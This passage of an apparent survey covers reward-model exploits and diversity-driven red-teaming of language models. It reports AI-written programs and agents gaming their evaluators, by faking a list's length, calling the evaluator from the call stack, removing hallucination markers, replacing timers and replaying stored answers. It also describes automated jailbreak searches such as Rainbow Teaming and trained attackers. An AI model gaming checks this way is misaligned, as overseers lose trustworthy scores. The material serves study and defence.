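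A reward model on which the search makes only small gains may still be of little use if its scores hardly depend on whether an answer is correct. *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely several models' scores tracked correctness. The correlation was 0.43 for Qwen's model and only 0.10 for one from RLHFlow.

Shihab and Afrin also tested whether exploits found on one model worked on the other. All of those found on Qwen's model raised the score on RLHFlow's, and 93 percent of those found on RLHFlow's raised the score on Qwen's, counting any rise, however small. If the second figure covers all 645 exploits found on RLHFlow's model, about 600 of them raised Qwen's score. That is hard to reconcile with the search on Qwen's model, which found only 44 exploits among edits of the same types. The transfer test may have used a smaller selection.

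The search found no exploits in a third model, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, because the program that read the scores couldn't interpret this model's output and returned zero every time. Shihab and Afrin left the run out of their results, and recommend checking a score reader against known examples before attacking a model. In the *EST-PRM* experiments, which read this model's scores with a program made for it, padding solutions with extra steps raised the score by more than 10 percent in about one solution in eight.

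### Simpler searches did as well or better

Shihab and Afrin compared MAP-Elites with random edits, trying every cell in turn, and a search that kept only the strongest attack, giving each method 45 evaluations per problem. The main-text figures appear to cover all 107 problems, because they are reported alongside the results of the full run. An appendix gives separate figures for the 54 problems set aside to evaluate repairs.

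| Search | Cells with an exploit, apparently all 107 problems | Cells with an exploit, 54 problems | Average best gain, 54 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 40% | 40% | 0.021 |
| Random edits | 48% | 40% | 0.022 |
| Every cell in turn | 48% | 48% | 0.024 |
| Strongest attack only | 12% | 18% | 0.009 |

MAP-Elites never performed best, probably because it kept returning to cells it had already tried. In the smaller run of 67 solutions, it reached about 18 of the 25 cells per solution in 45 attempts, while trying each cell once covers all 25 in 25 attempts.

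The search for the strongest attack did worst on both measures, which fits the earlier argument that an ordinary optimiser gets stuck on one exploit. But random edits avoided that problem just as well as an archive did. MAP-Elites might have an advantage on a grid too large to try cell by cell, but Shihab and Afrin didn't test one. They don't claim that MAP-Elites is the better search method. They value the archive because it sorts the exploits by type and size.

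### Repair worked with exploits from any source

The archive also did no better as a source of training data. Shihab and Afrin split the problems into 53 for repair and 54 for evaluation, and fixed their measures of success before seeing the results. They searched the repair half and found 20 exploits. They then trained Qwen's model to score each exploit below the correct solution it came from, while keeping its scores for ordinary solutions close to their original values. After training, they ran a new search on the evaluation half.

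Before the repair, the search found exploits on 8 of the 54 problems. After training on exploits from MAP-Elites, it found them on 2, 3 or 4, depending on the training run. Training on exploits from random edits, from trying every cell or from keeping only the strongest attacks reduced the number to 2 in every run. Training on ordinary solutions alone left it at 8.

Concentrating on the strongest exploit was therefore enough here. But all 20 exploits from MAP-Elites were verification padding and varied only in magnitude and in the problem attacked. So the experiment couldn't show whether a varied training set helps when a reward model has several unrelated loopholes. Shihab and Afrin had also planned to train on some types of edit and evaluate on another, but they held back verification padding, which left nothing to train on.

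The repair was incomplete. With MAP-Elites exploits, it reduced the largest gain from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212. An earlier repair with a simpler training method seemed more successful. It cut the number of exploits from 44 to 1 on GSM8K and from 41 to 0 on MATH-500. But the GSM8K figures, at least, didn't come from a matched comparison, so the results on the 54 problems are more reliable.

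The repaired model became better at ranking correct solutions above damaged ones, but its scores became less accurate as probabilities because they were too high for both. This might not matter to a developer who only picks the top-scoring solution, but one who accepts every solution above a fixed score would have to reset that threshold.

Shihab and Afrin also tried new wordings of the same edits. Even before the repair, the new wordings worked as exploits on only about 2 of the 54 problems, compared with 8 for the original wordings. So two edits in the same cell can differ a lot in how well they work, and a search that uses one set of wordings gives little information about the others.

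### What a short list of edits found

A tester can also use fixed edits instead of a search. *EST-PRM* (Shihab and colleagues, June 2026) applied three kinds of edit to 4,687 solutions: adding steps that restated earlier ones, reordering independent steps, or inserting words such as "clearly" and "by definition". The edits were meant to leave the answer unchanged, so a good reward model's score should barely have moved. The table shows how often the score rose by more than 10 percent. All five models used the mean.

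| Model | Restated steps | Reordered steps | Confident words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 47.6% | 21.5% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 38.8% | 15.1% | 8.1% |
| Math-Shepherd | 22.4% | 32.8% | 6.5% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM | 11.8% | 30.2% | 9.5% |
| RLHFlow-PRM | 1.9% | 1.4% | 2.8% |

Of the three edits tested, reordering had the largest effect on Math-Shepherd and Skywork. The later MAP-Elites grid has no cell for reordering, so a search of that grid could not have found this weakness.

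Testing a list of edits misses any edit that isn't on the list, and it doesn't adjust or combine edits to get a larger rise in reward. Because the edits leave the answers unchanged, it also doesn't show whether a wrong solution can score higher than the correct one it came from, which is what exploit gain measures.

Longer lists of tricks give similar results for reward models that score a whole answer at once. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight of these models on a fixed catalogue of tricks, and each model did poorly in at least one category. On average, the models scored the good answer above the manipulated one in 68 to 84 percent of pairs. In the hedge-stripping category, one model did so in only 21 percent. A tester who tried a single trick on all eight models could easily miss the trick that works best on a particular model.

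### An attacker that looks for disagreement

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to write bad answers that score well. Their method, Adv-RM, also targets reward models that score whole answers. There is often no known correct answer to check against, so it uses a second reward model to judge whether an answer is bad. Provided that the target scores the answer above a typical one, the attacker's reward is

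target's score − λ × second model's score,

where λ is a number between 8 and 12. Suppose that λ is 10. An answer that scores 2 with the target and −3 with the second model earns the attacker 32. One that scores 2 with both earns −18.

People who compared the answers judged the attack successful in 100, 83 and 79 percent of cases on three leading reward models. Neither of two simpler attacks exceeded 24 percent on any model. In the examples, each model had a different weakness. One gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the question, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation.

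Adv-RM would miss any bad answer that both models score highly. If the second model had the same weakness for repeated questions, the attacker would lose reward by using it. The attacker also gets no extra reward for finding a second weakness once it has one that works.

Bukharin and colleagues partly make up for this by retraining the reward model on the bad answers and attacking it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded. The model may have had few weaknesses left, or this kind of attacker may just have been unable to find them. The two rounds tripled the computation needed for the usual training process.

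Shihab and Afrin also found that about 1,000 bad answers gave the best results and that adding more made the trained language model worse. They suspect the answers were too similar to one another. A quality-diversity search might supply more varied answers, but their repair experiment gives no evidence that this would help.

An attacker with access to the reward model's weights can also calculate which changes to the text would raise the score. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) used this method to raise process reward models' scores for invalid reasoning. The method needs no list of edits, but it still optimizes only for a higher score and doesn't reward finding a different kind of flaw.

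### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

Adv-RM's attacker writes more or less readable text. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) removes that limit. Its attacker is also a language model, but a program uses a fixed table to replace each of its tokens (words or parts of words) with another before the text reaches the reward model. This turns a sensible sentence into a jumble of code, punctuation and fragments of several languages. The attacker learns from the reward model's output alone which jumbles get high scores.

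The main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had ranked first on a public test of reward models. GPT-5's answers scored 17.5 on average. With a table that randomly shuffled the vocabulary, the attacker's gibberish averaged 43.8, and all 800 samples scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same question. With a different table, 97.6 percent of samples scored higher.

Random tokens never beat GPT-5, and the shuffled text did so only about 1 percent of the time before training. The reward model therefore doesn't overrate gibberish in general, and the attacker had to find particular patterns. Length also mattered, and a tester who tried only short samples would have missed the exploit. With the second table, the first 1,792 tokens of an answer scored about 7 on average, well below GPT-5, while the full 2,048 tokens scored above 30.

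This attack would miss almost every exploit that depends on meaning. Verification padding works because each added step reads like a reasonable check, and text changed by the replacement table no longer reads that way. A developer could also block much of what the attack finds with a filter that rejects unreadable text, but the filter would not stop padding, repeated questions or missing punctuation.

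## What exploits appear when language models write the candidate solutions?

The search for exploits of process reward models used five kinds of hand-written edit. A language model can write its own edits, and when the candidates are programs, an edit can be any code the model can produce. Researchers mostly use language models this way to discover better algorithms, not to test reward functions, so they found most of the exploits they report by accident, as in earlier artificial evolution. The reward function is a program, called an evaluator, that runs each candidate and scores the result.

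### How AlphaEvolve works

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a Google DeepMind system that improves programs in this way. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes the evaluator. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. Draw a parent program from a database, along with some other earlier programs as inspiration.
2. Put these programs and their scores into a prompt that asks a language model to improve the parent.
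3. Apply the model's changes, which usually replace particular blocks of code.
4. Run the new program through the evaluator and, if it looks promising, add it to the database.

A language model trained on a lot of code wastes far fewer attempts than random mutation. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, used millions of samples from a smaller language model, while AlphaEvolve needs only thousands. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best earlier method for that case.

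Novikov and colleagues describe the database's diversity mechanism in one sentence, which says it is inspired by MAP-Elites and island models. Island models keep several separate populations and occasionally copy the best programs from one to another. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) notes that they give no further details, but it describes OpenEvolve, an open-source system of the same kind. In OpenEvolve, each island has its own grid, and a new program competes for a cell on its parent's island.

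The axes of such grids usually describe the code. *RankEvolve* (2026), which evolves methods for retrieving documents, uses a program's length and how much its text differs from the rest of the population as its axes. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) lists length and complexity as typical measures.

These axes suit a search for algorithms but not a search for exploits. The same exploit written in 50 lines and in 500 could fill two cells, and two unrelated exploits of similar length could compete for one cell. Islands give a lower-scoring exploit some protection until the next exchange. But the exchange copies the top scorers, so an exploit with a hugely inflated score would be among the first programs to spread. It would also probably appear in later prompts as an example of good work.

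### A list with a false length

In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. They call reward hacking a frequent failure but don't count the cases. One user reported that AlphaEvolve "created a new class type list in which it updated the meaning of length". Another kind of exploit earned a high score by returning a type of data that the evaluator didn't expect.

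An invented example shows how the list exploit could work, since Bäuerle and colleagues don't give its code. Suppose the task is to place as many points as possible on a grid with no three in a line. The evaluator checks every group of three points, then calls the list's length function and uses the result as the score. A normal program returns 20 valid points and scores 20. The exploit returns the same 20 points in a new kind of list whose length function always gives 1,000. The points pass the check, and the program scores 1,000.

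This exploit didn't require editing the evaluator, which AlphaEvolve can't do. The evaluator relied on the length reported by the returned object. A designer could prevent this by copying the points into an ordinary list before counting them, but would first have to realise that a list's reported length might be wrong.

### Finding the evaluator on the call stack

In the CloudCast task, a program has to plan cheap data transfers between cloud-computing services. The score is 1/(1 + cost), so a plan that costs $99 scores 0.01. Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026) used the task to compare search methods in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*. They read some of the programs that Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote and found that not all planned the transfers from the information provided.

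While a program runs, the computer keeps a record, known as the call stack, of which function called which. The evaluator had called the candidate, so the evaluator's functions were on the stack. One candidate searched the stack for functions named "sim", "eval" and "runner", then tried to use them to score several plans itself and pick the best. The names are so generic that they look like guesses at what an evaluator would contain.

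Genuine solutions scored at most about 0.01, while the exploits typically scored above 0.015, meaning a cost below about $66. Even if such a plan were really cheap on the test cases, the program would be of little use to a company, because the evaluator would not be on the call stack when the program planned a real transfer. Running the candidate in a separate process, with no access to the evaluator's functions, would remove this loophole.

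### An agent that removed the markers

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies evolution to coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write and run code. It starts with one agent, which rewrites its own code to produce new agents. Each new agent is scored on a coding test, and an archive keeps every agent that still runs and can still edit code, however low its score. Agents with higher scores and fewer offspring are more likely to become parents.

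In the main experiments, the best agent's success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 percent. The exploit came from a side experiment that tried to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements by a language model. A checker used marker tokens to detect hallucinations. Agent 114 removed the markers and got a perfect score.

Hiding the checker from the agents made this kind of hacking less frequent but didn't end it. An agent doesn't need to read the checker's code if it can see the markers and infer what they are for. This exploit resembles the evolved program's deletion of the files of correct answers, since both removed something the scoring depended on.

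### Timers, stored answers and borrowed code

Many groups use language models to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors, and score the kernels by speed. *CUDA Agent* (2026) notes that reward hacking affected earlier work by Lange and colleagues. That work is most likely Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to evolve kernels.

*SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a test of kernel-writing agents, reports how often each kind of exploit appeared. Its checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5 percent of the total. The four most common kinds were:

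| Exploit | How it works | Submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | Calculates with less precise numbers, then converts the result to the required format | 259 |
| Replaced timer | Overwrites the functions that measure running time | 134 |
| Hidden work | Moves work to a separate queue that the timer doesn't record | 100 |
| Stored answers | Saves the results of the correctness check and replays them during the speed test | 67 |

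With both the replaced timer and the redefined list, the candidate changes the meaning of something the evaluator's code uses, without editing the code itself.

*CUDA-L1* (2025), which trained a model by reinforcement learning, also reported an exploit that hid work. The exploit produced an apparent 18-fold speedup, although the computation was no faster.

*Kevin* (2025), another reinforcement-learning project, found three simpler exploits. The model copied the reference solution, wrapped a broken kernel in code that fell back on the reference when the kernel failed, or defined its answer as an empty extension of the reference. The developers gave zero reward to any answer containing words that these exploits relied on. These bans are crude because a legitimate kernel could contain some of the same words. All three exploits rely on existing code for the calculation, so a single test of whether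 the new kernel had done it might have replaced the bans.

### Why a language model can reach these exploits

For the list exploit, a program must define a new kind of list, give it a false length function and return the points in that list. These changes affect the score only when all three are present.

Suppose, for illustration, that a random mutation produces each of these three parts once in a thousand attempts. All three would then appear together about once in a billion attempts. Evolution could also collect them one at a time, but an ordinary search would not favor keeping the first two, because neither raises the score. A language model can write all three in one edit, because its training data includes many examples of programmers redefining how an object behaves. It may also have learned what evaluators usually look like, as the search for functions called "eval" suggests.

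Random edits can find exploits that need only a small change. Earlier evolutionary searches produced a sorting program that returned an empty list and programs that slept to save processor time. Language models should therefore make the most difference in finding exploits with several parts that are useless separately. Dharna and colleagues go further and argue that large pretrained models can "supercharge" the familiar failures of optimisation. That is plausible, but none of the projects here compared language models with random edits on the same evaluator.

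A more capable mutation operator also makes the archive less important. MAP-Elites might keep a half-built exploit because its cell is otherwise empty, but the search doesn't need that stepping stone if the model can write the whole exploit at once.

### What the defences missed

AlphaEvolve's developers added a critique agent, a language model that reads the experiment's setup before the search begins and looks for known weaknesses. Users could also run a short test and inspect the results before starting an expensive search. Bäuerle and colleagues report that the critique agent caught common problems well, but that exploits still often emerged during the search. One user said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". The agent works from a list of patterns the developers had already seen, and a search can produce tens of thousands of programs, any of which might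 contain a new exploit.

Mathematicians therefore ran short trial searches, inspected the results, changed the evaluator and started again. They looked at pictures of the graphs or arrangements of points that the programs produced, and rarely read the programs themselves, which could be more than 1,000 lines long. A picture of 20 points with a reported score of 1,000 would reveal the list exploit immediately. Pictures would help less with an exploit whose output looked reasonable.

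Other systems check candidates during the search. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes Vesper, in which a second agent reviews candidate programs and rejects those that exploit the evaluator. *SOL-ExecBench* combines a similar code review with checks while the kernel runs. Its figure of 14.5 percent is a minimum, because it can't include exploits that both methods missed.

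Sakarvadia and colleagues discarded CloudCast programs that scored above 0.015. This took almost no effort, but they could choose the limit only because they had already read some programs and knew roughly what legitimate ones could score. The filter would miss an exploit that raised a poor program's score to 0.009, and it would discard a real breakthrough that scored above the limit. They also applied it after the search, when an exploit could already have been the parent of many other programs and used up much of the budget.

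A stricter evaluator can remove a loophole. In the matrix experiments, AlphaEvolve's evaluator rounded every number in a solution to the nearest whole or half number before checking it, so a program couldn't score well with a method that was only approximately correct. A broader set of tests helps too. In one experiment in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the prompt asked for a construction that works for every whole number, but the evaluator tested only perfect squares. The program AlphaEvolve produced was optimal for all of the squares but only some of the other numbers.

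Zhang and colleagues tested their best agents on coding benchmarks that hadn't been used to evolve them. The agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9 percent of the problems on Polyglot, compared with 14.2 percent for the original agent. The agent evolved on Polyglot showed a smaller gain on SWE-bench, from 20 to 24.5 percent. The researchers take these results as evidence that the agents hadn't merely exploited quirks of one benchmark. This is a good check because an exploit of one evaluator will often fail on another, but it wouldn't catch exploits of a flaw that both evaluators share.

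### Does the credit belong to diversity or to the model?

A language-model search might find exploits because its archive keeps varied programs or because the model writes strong ones. The three exploits in *Kevin* came from reinforcement learning without such an archive, so at least simple exploits don't seem to require one.

An ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what changes, could help distinguish between the two explanations. Several ablations exist, but they measure scores rather than exploits. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve does better with stronger language models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) replaced MAP-Elites with a rule that kept only the highest-scoring programs, and concluded that MAP-Elites was necessary to beat AlphaEvolve's results. Zhang and colleagues found that their system did worse when they removed its archive, so that each new agent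 had to build on the latest one.

Sakarvadia and colleagues ran a broader comparison and got a less favourable result. They built 12 simple search methods, then added rules that reject new candidates too similar to those already in the population. They also tested three published systems designed to preserve diversity, including OpenEvolve. The table gives averages for CloudCast and for the task of finding the shortest route through 100 cities. Diversity is 1 minus the average similarity between candidates.

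| Search | CloudCast diversity | CloudCast best score | Route diversity | Shortest route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple methods | 0.127 | 0.0098 | 0.095 | 1,719 |
| With similarity rules | 0.142 | 0.0097–0.0098 | 0.100 | 1,721–1,777 |
| Published systems | 0.168 | 0.0095 | 0.259 | 1,772 |

More diversity didn't bring better scores on either task, although the averages for the three published systems are very uncertain. On other tasks, some of the similarity rules or published systems helped slightly. Asking the model for many independent improvements to the starting program generally gave more varied candidates than the simple methods, much as restarts sometimes beat purpose-built methods in the football game. The quality of the first 15 candidates predicted the final score better than diversity did. Using part of the budget for independent attempts, then starting the search from the best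 one, improved the published systems' results by 2 to 21 percent.

None of these ablations measured how many exploits were found, so they don't show which part is responsible for finding them. A system that scores higher may have found better algorithms, better exploits or both. The CloudCast experiments could provide a first answer, because Sakarvadia and colleagues ran them with and without the similarity rules and with two versions of Gemini. Someone could take the programs that the 0.015 filter removed, sort them by how they obtained their scores, and count the different exploits that each combination of rule and model produced.

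## How does diversity-driven red-teaming of language models work?

Red-teaming means searching for inputs that make a system misbehave. People red-team language models by hand or with automated programs. A program that searches only for the most harmful reply tends to repeat one kind of attack, so several groups have adapted MAP-Elites and similar methods to search for many different prompts.

Diversity-driven red-teaming searches for prompts that make a target model fail, whereas the searches described so far look for flaws in the reward function. The search varies the prompt, the target model replies, and a judge, which serves as the reward function, rates how harmful the reply is.

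A tester of reward functions could reuse most of the components, including the grid, the language model that rewrites candidates and the filters that remove near-copies. The tester would need to replace the judge's verdict, because a harmful reply is a failure in itself, while a high reward is a failure only when the output is bad. The tester therefore also needs an independent check that the output is bad, like the one built into exploit gain.

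### The Rainbow Teaming loop

The method that most later work builds on comes from Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*. Its lead author also developed MADRID, the football archive described earlier. Rainbow Teaming's grid has ten risk categories, such as fraud or self-harm, and ten attack styles, such as role play or deliberate misspelling. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt. The program fills the grid with prompts written from scratch and then repeats five steps:

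1. Pick a stored prompt at random, and choose a different cell to aim for, favouring cells whose current prompts work poorly.
2. Have a language model, the mutator, rewrite the prompt for the new risk category and then rewrite the result in the new attack style.
3. Discard the new prompt if its wording is too close to its parent's.
4. Send it to the target model and collect the reply.
5. Show a second language model, the judge, this reply and the reply to the prompt already in that cell. Keep whichever prompt drew the more unsafe reply.

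Unlike ordinary MAP-Elites, Rainbow Teaming can choose a cell before generating a prompt for it, because a language model can follow an instruction to write a particular kind of prompt. This directs effort to neglected cells. But the archive then classifies each prompt by the instruction, so a prompt goes into the requested style's cell even if the mutator didn't write it in that style.

The judge compares two replies instead of scoring each one because, on a fixed scale, the program can't recognise a better prompt once one has the top score. Samvelyan and colleagues also cite evidence that language models agree with people more often when they compare two answers than when they grade one, and they expect comparisons to make the judge harder to exploit. The judge compares each pair several times with the order swapped, in case it favours whichever reply comes first, and the majority verdict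 decides the result.

### What Rainbow Teaming found in 2024

Samvelyan and colleagues measured success with two classifiers that took no part in choosing the winners. GPT-4 checked whether a reply was unsafe in any way, and Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, checked whether it was unsafe in its cell's risk category. Llama Guard's scores did, however, influence which cells the program aimed for. On 100 test cases, two people agreed with each other 83 percent of the time, and the classifiers agreed with people 81 and 78 percent of the time.

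After 2,000 rounds, GPT-4 classified about 92 percent of the prompts in the archive as successful against two Meta models, Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98 percent as successful against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. All four are small models from 2023 and 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems.

Rainbow Teaming did better than two reduced versions of itself, one that wrote every prompt from scratch and one that mutated prompts only within their own cells. So a prompt that works in one cell seems to be a useful starting point for another.

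In an experiment with trivia questions, the archive helped, but a language model without one achieved most of the same result. The search looked for questions that the target model answered wrongly, judged against a larger model's answers, and the grid sorted them by topic, question word and length. The full method filled 97 percent of the cells, with an average score of 0.91. Writing every question from scratch, without an archive, filled 90 percent, with an average of 0.79.

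The wording filter in step 3 discarded about a quarter of the new prompts. Without it, the success rate rose from 92 to 99 percent, but the archive became much more repetitive. Self-BLEU, which measures how much the prompts' wording overlaps, rose from 0.42 to 0.79. The risk categories aren't mutually exclusive, so one effective prompt can spread to many cells with hardly any changes.

### Do the finds transfer, and can training remove them?

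Samvelyan and colleagues also tried the prompts in each archive on other models. The table gives the success rates, where a prompt succeeded if Llama Guard classified any of four replies as unsafe.

| Archive built on | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 95% | 57% | 64% | 67% | 48% |
| Llama 3 | 36% | 90% | 82% | 75% | 66% |
| Mistral | 1% | 10% | 96% | 65% | 12% |
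| Vicuna | 3% | 16% | 93% | 93% | 41% |

Prompts found on the more robust models usually worked on the weaker ones, but prompts found on the weaker models mostly failed on the Llama models. A tester of several models could therefore start with the most robust. But only 36 percent of the prompts found on Llama 3 worked on Llama 2, so even the two Llama models had partly different weaknesses.

They then used the prompts they had found as training data. They built 15 archives totalling 1,500 prompts against Llama 2-chat 7B, and had a larger model write a refusal for each prompt in 12 of the archives. After training on these refusals, Llama 2-chat 7B failed on 0.3 percent of the prompts in the other three archives, down from 92 percent. Its scores on two tests of maths and general knowledge fell by less than one percentage point.

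But when they ran a new search against the repaired model, 39 percent of the resulting prompts succeeded. The 0.3 percent success rate came from prompts that the original search had found on the old model, so it mostly reflected that the model had learned to refuse that kind of prompt. The new search could adapt to the repaired model's remaining weaknesses. Developers of a reward model could similarly overestimate a repair if they tested it only on exploits held back from the original search.

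### Several prompts per cell

Like MAP-Elites, Rainbow Teaming keeps only one entry per cell, so it discards other prompts it finds. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) lets each cell hold any number of prompts. In each round, the program writes a batch of candidates, and a judge estimates the probability that the target model's reply to each one is unsafe. The program adds every candidate with an estimate above 0.6 to the cell and keeps the prompts already there.

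Against one model, Ministral 8B, this produced 10,418 unique prompts, while Rainbow Teaming's grid can hold only 100. No two of these prompts are identical, but the rule for adding a prompt to a cell doesn't check whether the cell already holds a similar one, so the number of separate weaknesses could be far smaller.

RainbowPlus also had higher success rates. Across six sets of starting prompts, 70 to 76 percent of its prompts worked on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 36 to 47 percent for Rainbow Teaming. Some of this lead may come from more attempts. Both methods ran for 1,000 rounds, but RainbowPlus repeats the mutation 20 times per round. If Rainbow Teaming generated its usual single candidate per round, RainbowPlus had up to 20 times as many attempts.

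### Evolving strategies instead of texts

Mitra (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, evolves a short description of each attack, which a program turns into a prompt. The description names a strategy, such as role play or a hypothetical scenario, and a way of encoding the text. The grid has 216 cells, one for each combination of six strategies, six encodings and six ranges of length. This lets a safety team see which kind of attack works without reading hundreds of prompts.

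The models differed in which strategies they resisted. GPT-4o-mini refused role play but not some hypothetical scenarios, while Gemini 2.0 Flash refused appeals to authority but not some direct requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave ambiguous replies to everything, so every attack on it got the same middling score and the search had no higher-scoring attacks to build on.

These profiles are based on a crude score from a program that looked for stock refusal phrases in each reply. Mitra estimates from a sample of 50 that the program misjudged about 12 percent of replies. Every prompt made the same vague request for something harmful, so a high score means the model didn't refuse, not that it gave dangerous help. The paper also describes a three-level scale in one place and a four-level scale in another, so it's unclear what the frequent scores of 0.8 mean.

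The search filled 36 of the 216 cells, counting those where the best attack failed. Some of the empty cells may be impossible to fill, since one fixed request leaves little room to vary the length. Trying every combination might have worked just as well, as it did on the grid for process reward models. There are only 36 pairs of strategy and encoding, and a run of 30 generations with 30 attacks each could try every pair 25 times.

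### Species instead of a grid

With a grid, the tester must name the kinds of attack in advance. In *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) instead group similar prompts into species as the search goes on. Their program usually picks parents from within species, so a weak species can still have offspring. If a species stops improving for several generations, the program stops breeding from it.

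They compared two measures of similarity. One uses sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The other uses a model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, and treats two prompts as similar if each implies the other.

They also compared two rules for forming a species. The leader rule adds a prompt if it is close enough to the species' best member. The chain rule adds a prompt if it is close to other members in a sufficiently crowded region, so a species can keep extending through neighboring prompts until some of its members have little in common.

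Each version ran ten times with 2,000 prompts per run. An automatic moderation tool scored the target's replies from 0 to 1, and the program cut the score by 15 percent for refusals. The table shows the median run.

| Similarity | Rule | Species at the end | Average score of the best 50 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Leader | 89 | 0.69 |
| Embeddings | Chain | 55 | 0.80 |
| Implication | Leader | 60.5 | 0.63 |
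| Implication | Chain | 2 | 0.80 |
| No species | None | None | 0.60 |

The chain rule looks better, but the runs varied so much that Shelar and Desell can't rule out that the two rules perform equally well. For both measures of similarity, the 95 percent interval for the difference includes zero.

The number of species was a poor measure of variety. In a test on a stored set of 3,139 prompts, the implication measure with the chain rule put unrelated topics into one huge species, and about 81 percent of the prompts it grouped were off-topic for their species. With embeddings and the same rule, under 2 percent were off-topic.

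Both of these versions reached a score of 0.80 in the live runs, but with very different prompts. With embeddings, the best prompts of 21 species scored above 0.9, and they covered 20 topics. With implication, 70 prompts outside any species scored above 0.9, but they covered only seven topics, and 34 of them descended from a single starting prompt.

In every version, the best 50 prompts became more alike as the search went on. Grouping prompts into species didn't prevent this. The program also has no grid, so there are no empty cells to show which kinds of attack it hasn't found.

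### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

All of these programs search for individual prompts. Another approach trains a language model, the attacker, to write them. The attacker writes a prompt, the target replies, and the attacker's reward is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the reply is harmful. Once trained, the attacker can produce new prompts without another search. But because it is trained only to maximise this reward, it tends to settle on the first kind of prompt it finds that scores well.

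In 2024, Hong and colleagues tried to prevent this with a curiosity bonus, which gives the attacker extra reward for prompts unlike its earlier ones. The bonus works like the novelty score in novelty search, but is added to a reward for success. It depends on how much the prompts' words or embeddings differ, so a request with new wording earns the bonus even if the targeted harm is the same.

Lee and colleagues applied a different idea in 2025. They trained the attacker as a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, a model that learns to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, write this reward as

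R(x) = p(x) · exp(h / β),

where p(x) is the probability that an ordinary language model would write prompt x, h is the average probability that the reply is harmful, and β is a setting. The p(x) term keeps the prompts readable.

Suppose an ordinary model is equally likely to write two prompts, with h at 0.9 for one and 0.8 for the other. With β at 0.1, the first has e¹, or about 2.7, times the reward of the second. If these were the only two prompts, a perfectly trained attacker would write the weaker one about 27 percent of the time, whereas an attacker that maximised h would eventually stop writing it. With β at 0.01, the ratio of rewards is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so even the perfectly trained attacker would almost never write the weaker prompt.

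This guarantee holds only for a perfectly trained attacker. In practice, Yun and colleagues found that a GFlowNet attacker still concentrates on a few easy kinds of prompt because it rarely finds the harder ones. In their examples from one attacker, three differently worded prompts all asked how to find out where someone lives.

### Training attackers to fill a grid

*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) combines trained attackers with a MAP-Elites grid of 14 risk categories and 11 attack styles. The program gives an attacker a risk category and an attack style to target. The reward is the product of three probabilities: that the reply is unsafe, that it falls in the target category and that the prompt uses the target style. If these are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the reward is 0.36. An attacker that always uses the same kind of prompt therefore gets little reward, even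 when the prompt produces unsafe replies.

The method uses four attackers and divides the attack styles among them. Every 400 training steps, it reassigns the styles based on which ones each attacker produces most. The grid stores successful prompts, and the attackers learn from both these and new prompts. Classifiers assign each finished prompt to a cell, so the method doesn't rely on the requested label as Rainbow Teaming does.

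Wang and colleagues report a QD score about 26 percent higher and coverage about 28 percent higher than those of earlier methods for training attackers. The earlier methods were at a disadvantage because they had not been trained to fill this grid.

### Retraining the target so that easy attacks stop working

Yun and colleagues took another approach with Active Attacks, which changes the target during the search. It adds two steps to the training of a GFlowNet attacker:

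1. At regular intervals, train the target to refuse all the successful prompts found so far.
2. Reset the attacker to its original state, clear its memory of earlier prompts and let it attack the updated target.

Prompts that used to work no longer earn a reward, so the new attacker has to find others. The process runs for five rounds by default, and variety stopped increasing after that in the reported tests. The extra training added only about 6 percent to the running time.

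The Active Attacks paper compared the two methods by training one copy of the target to refuse prompts from the ordinary GFlowNet attacker and another to refuse prompts from Active Attacks. About 31 percent of the Active Attacks prompts succeeded against the first copy, while 0.07 percent of the GFlowNet prompts succeeded against the second. The paper presents this as a gain of more than 400 times, but the two percentages are more informative because a few more GFlowNet successes would change the ratio enormously. They suggest that Active Attacks found nearly everything the GFlowNet attacker did, and much more.

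In a broader test on four small target models, each target faced attacks from all the methods.

| Source of the prompts used to train the target | Attacks blocked, on average |
|---|---|
| No training | 40% |
| Reward alone | 81% |
| Curiosity bonus | 83% |
| GFlowNet | 91% |
| Active Attacks | 99.7% |

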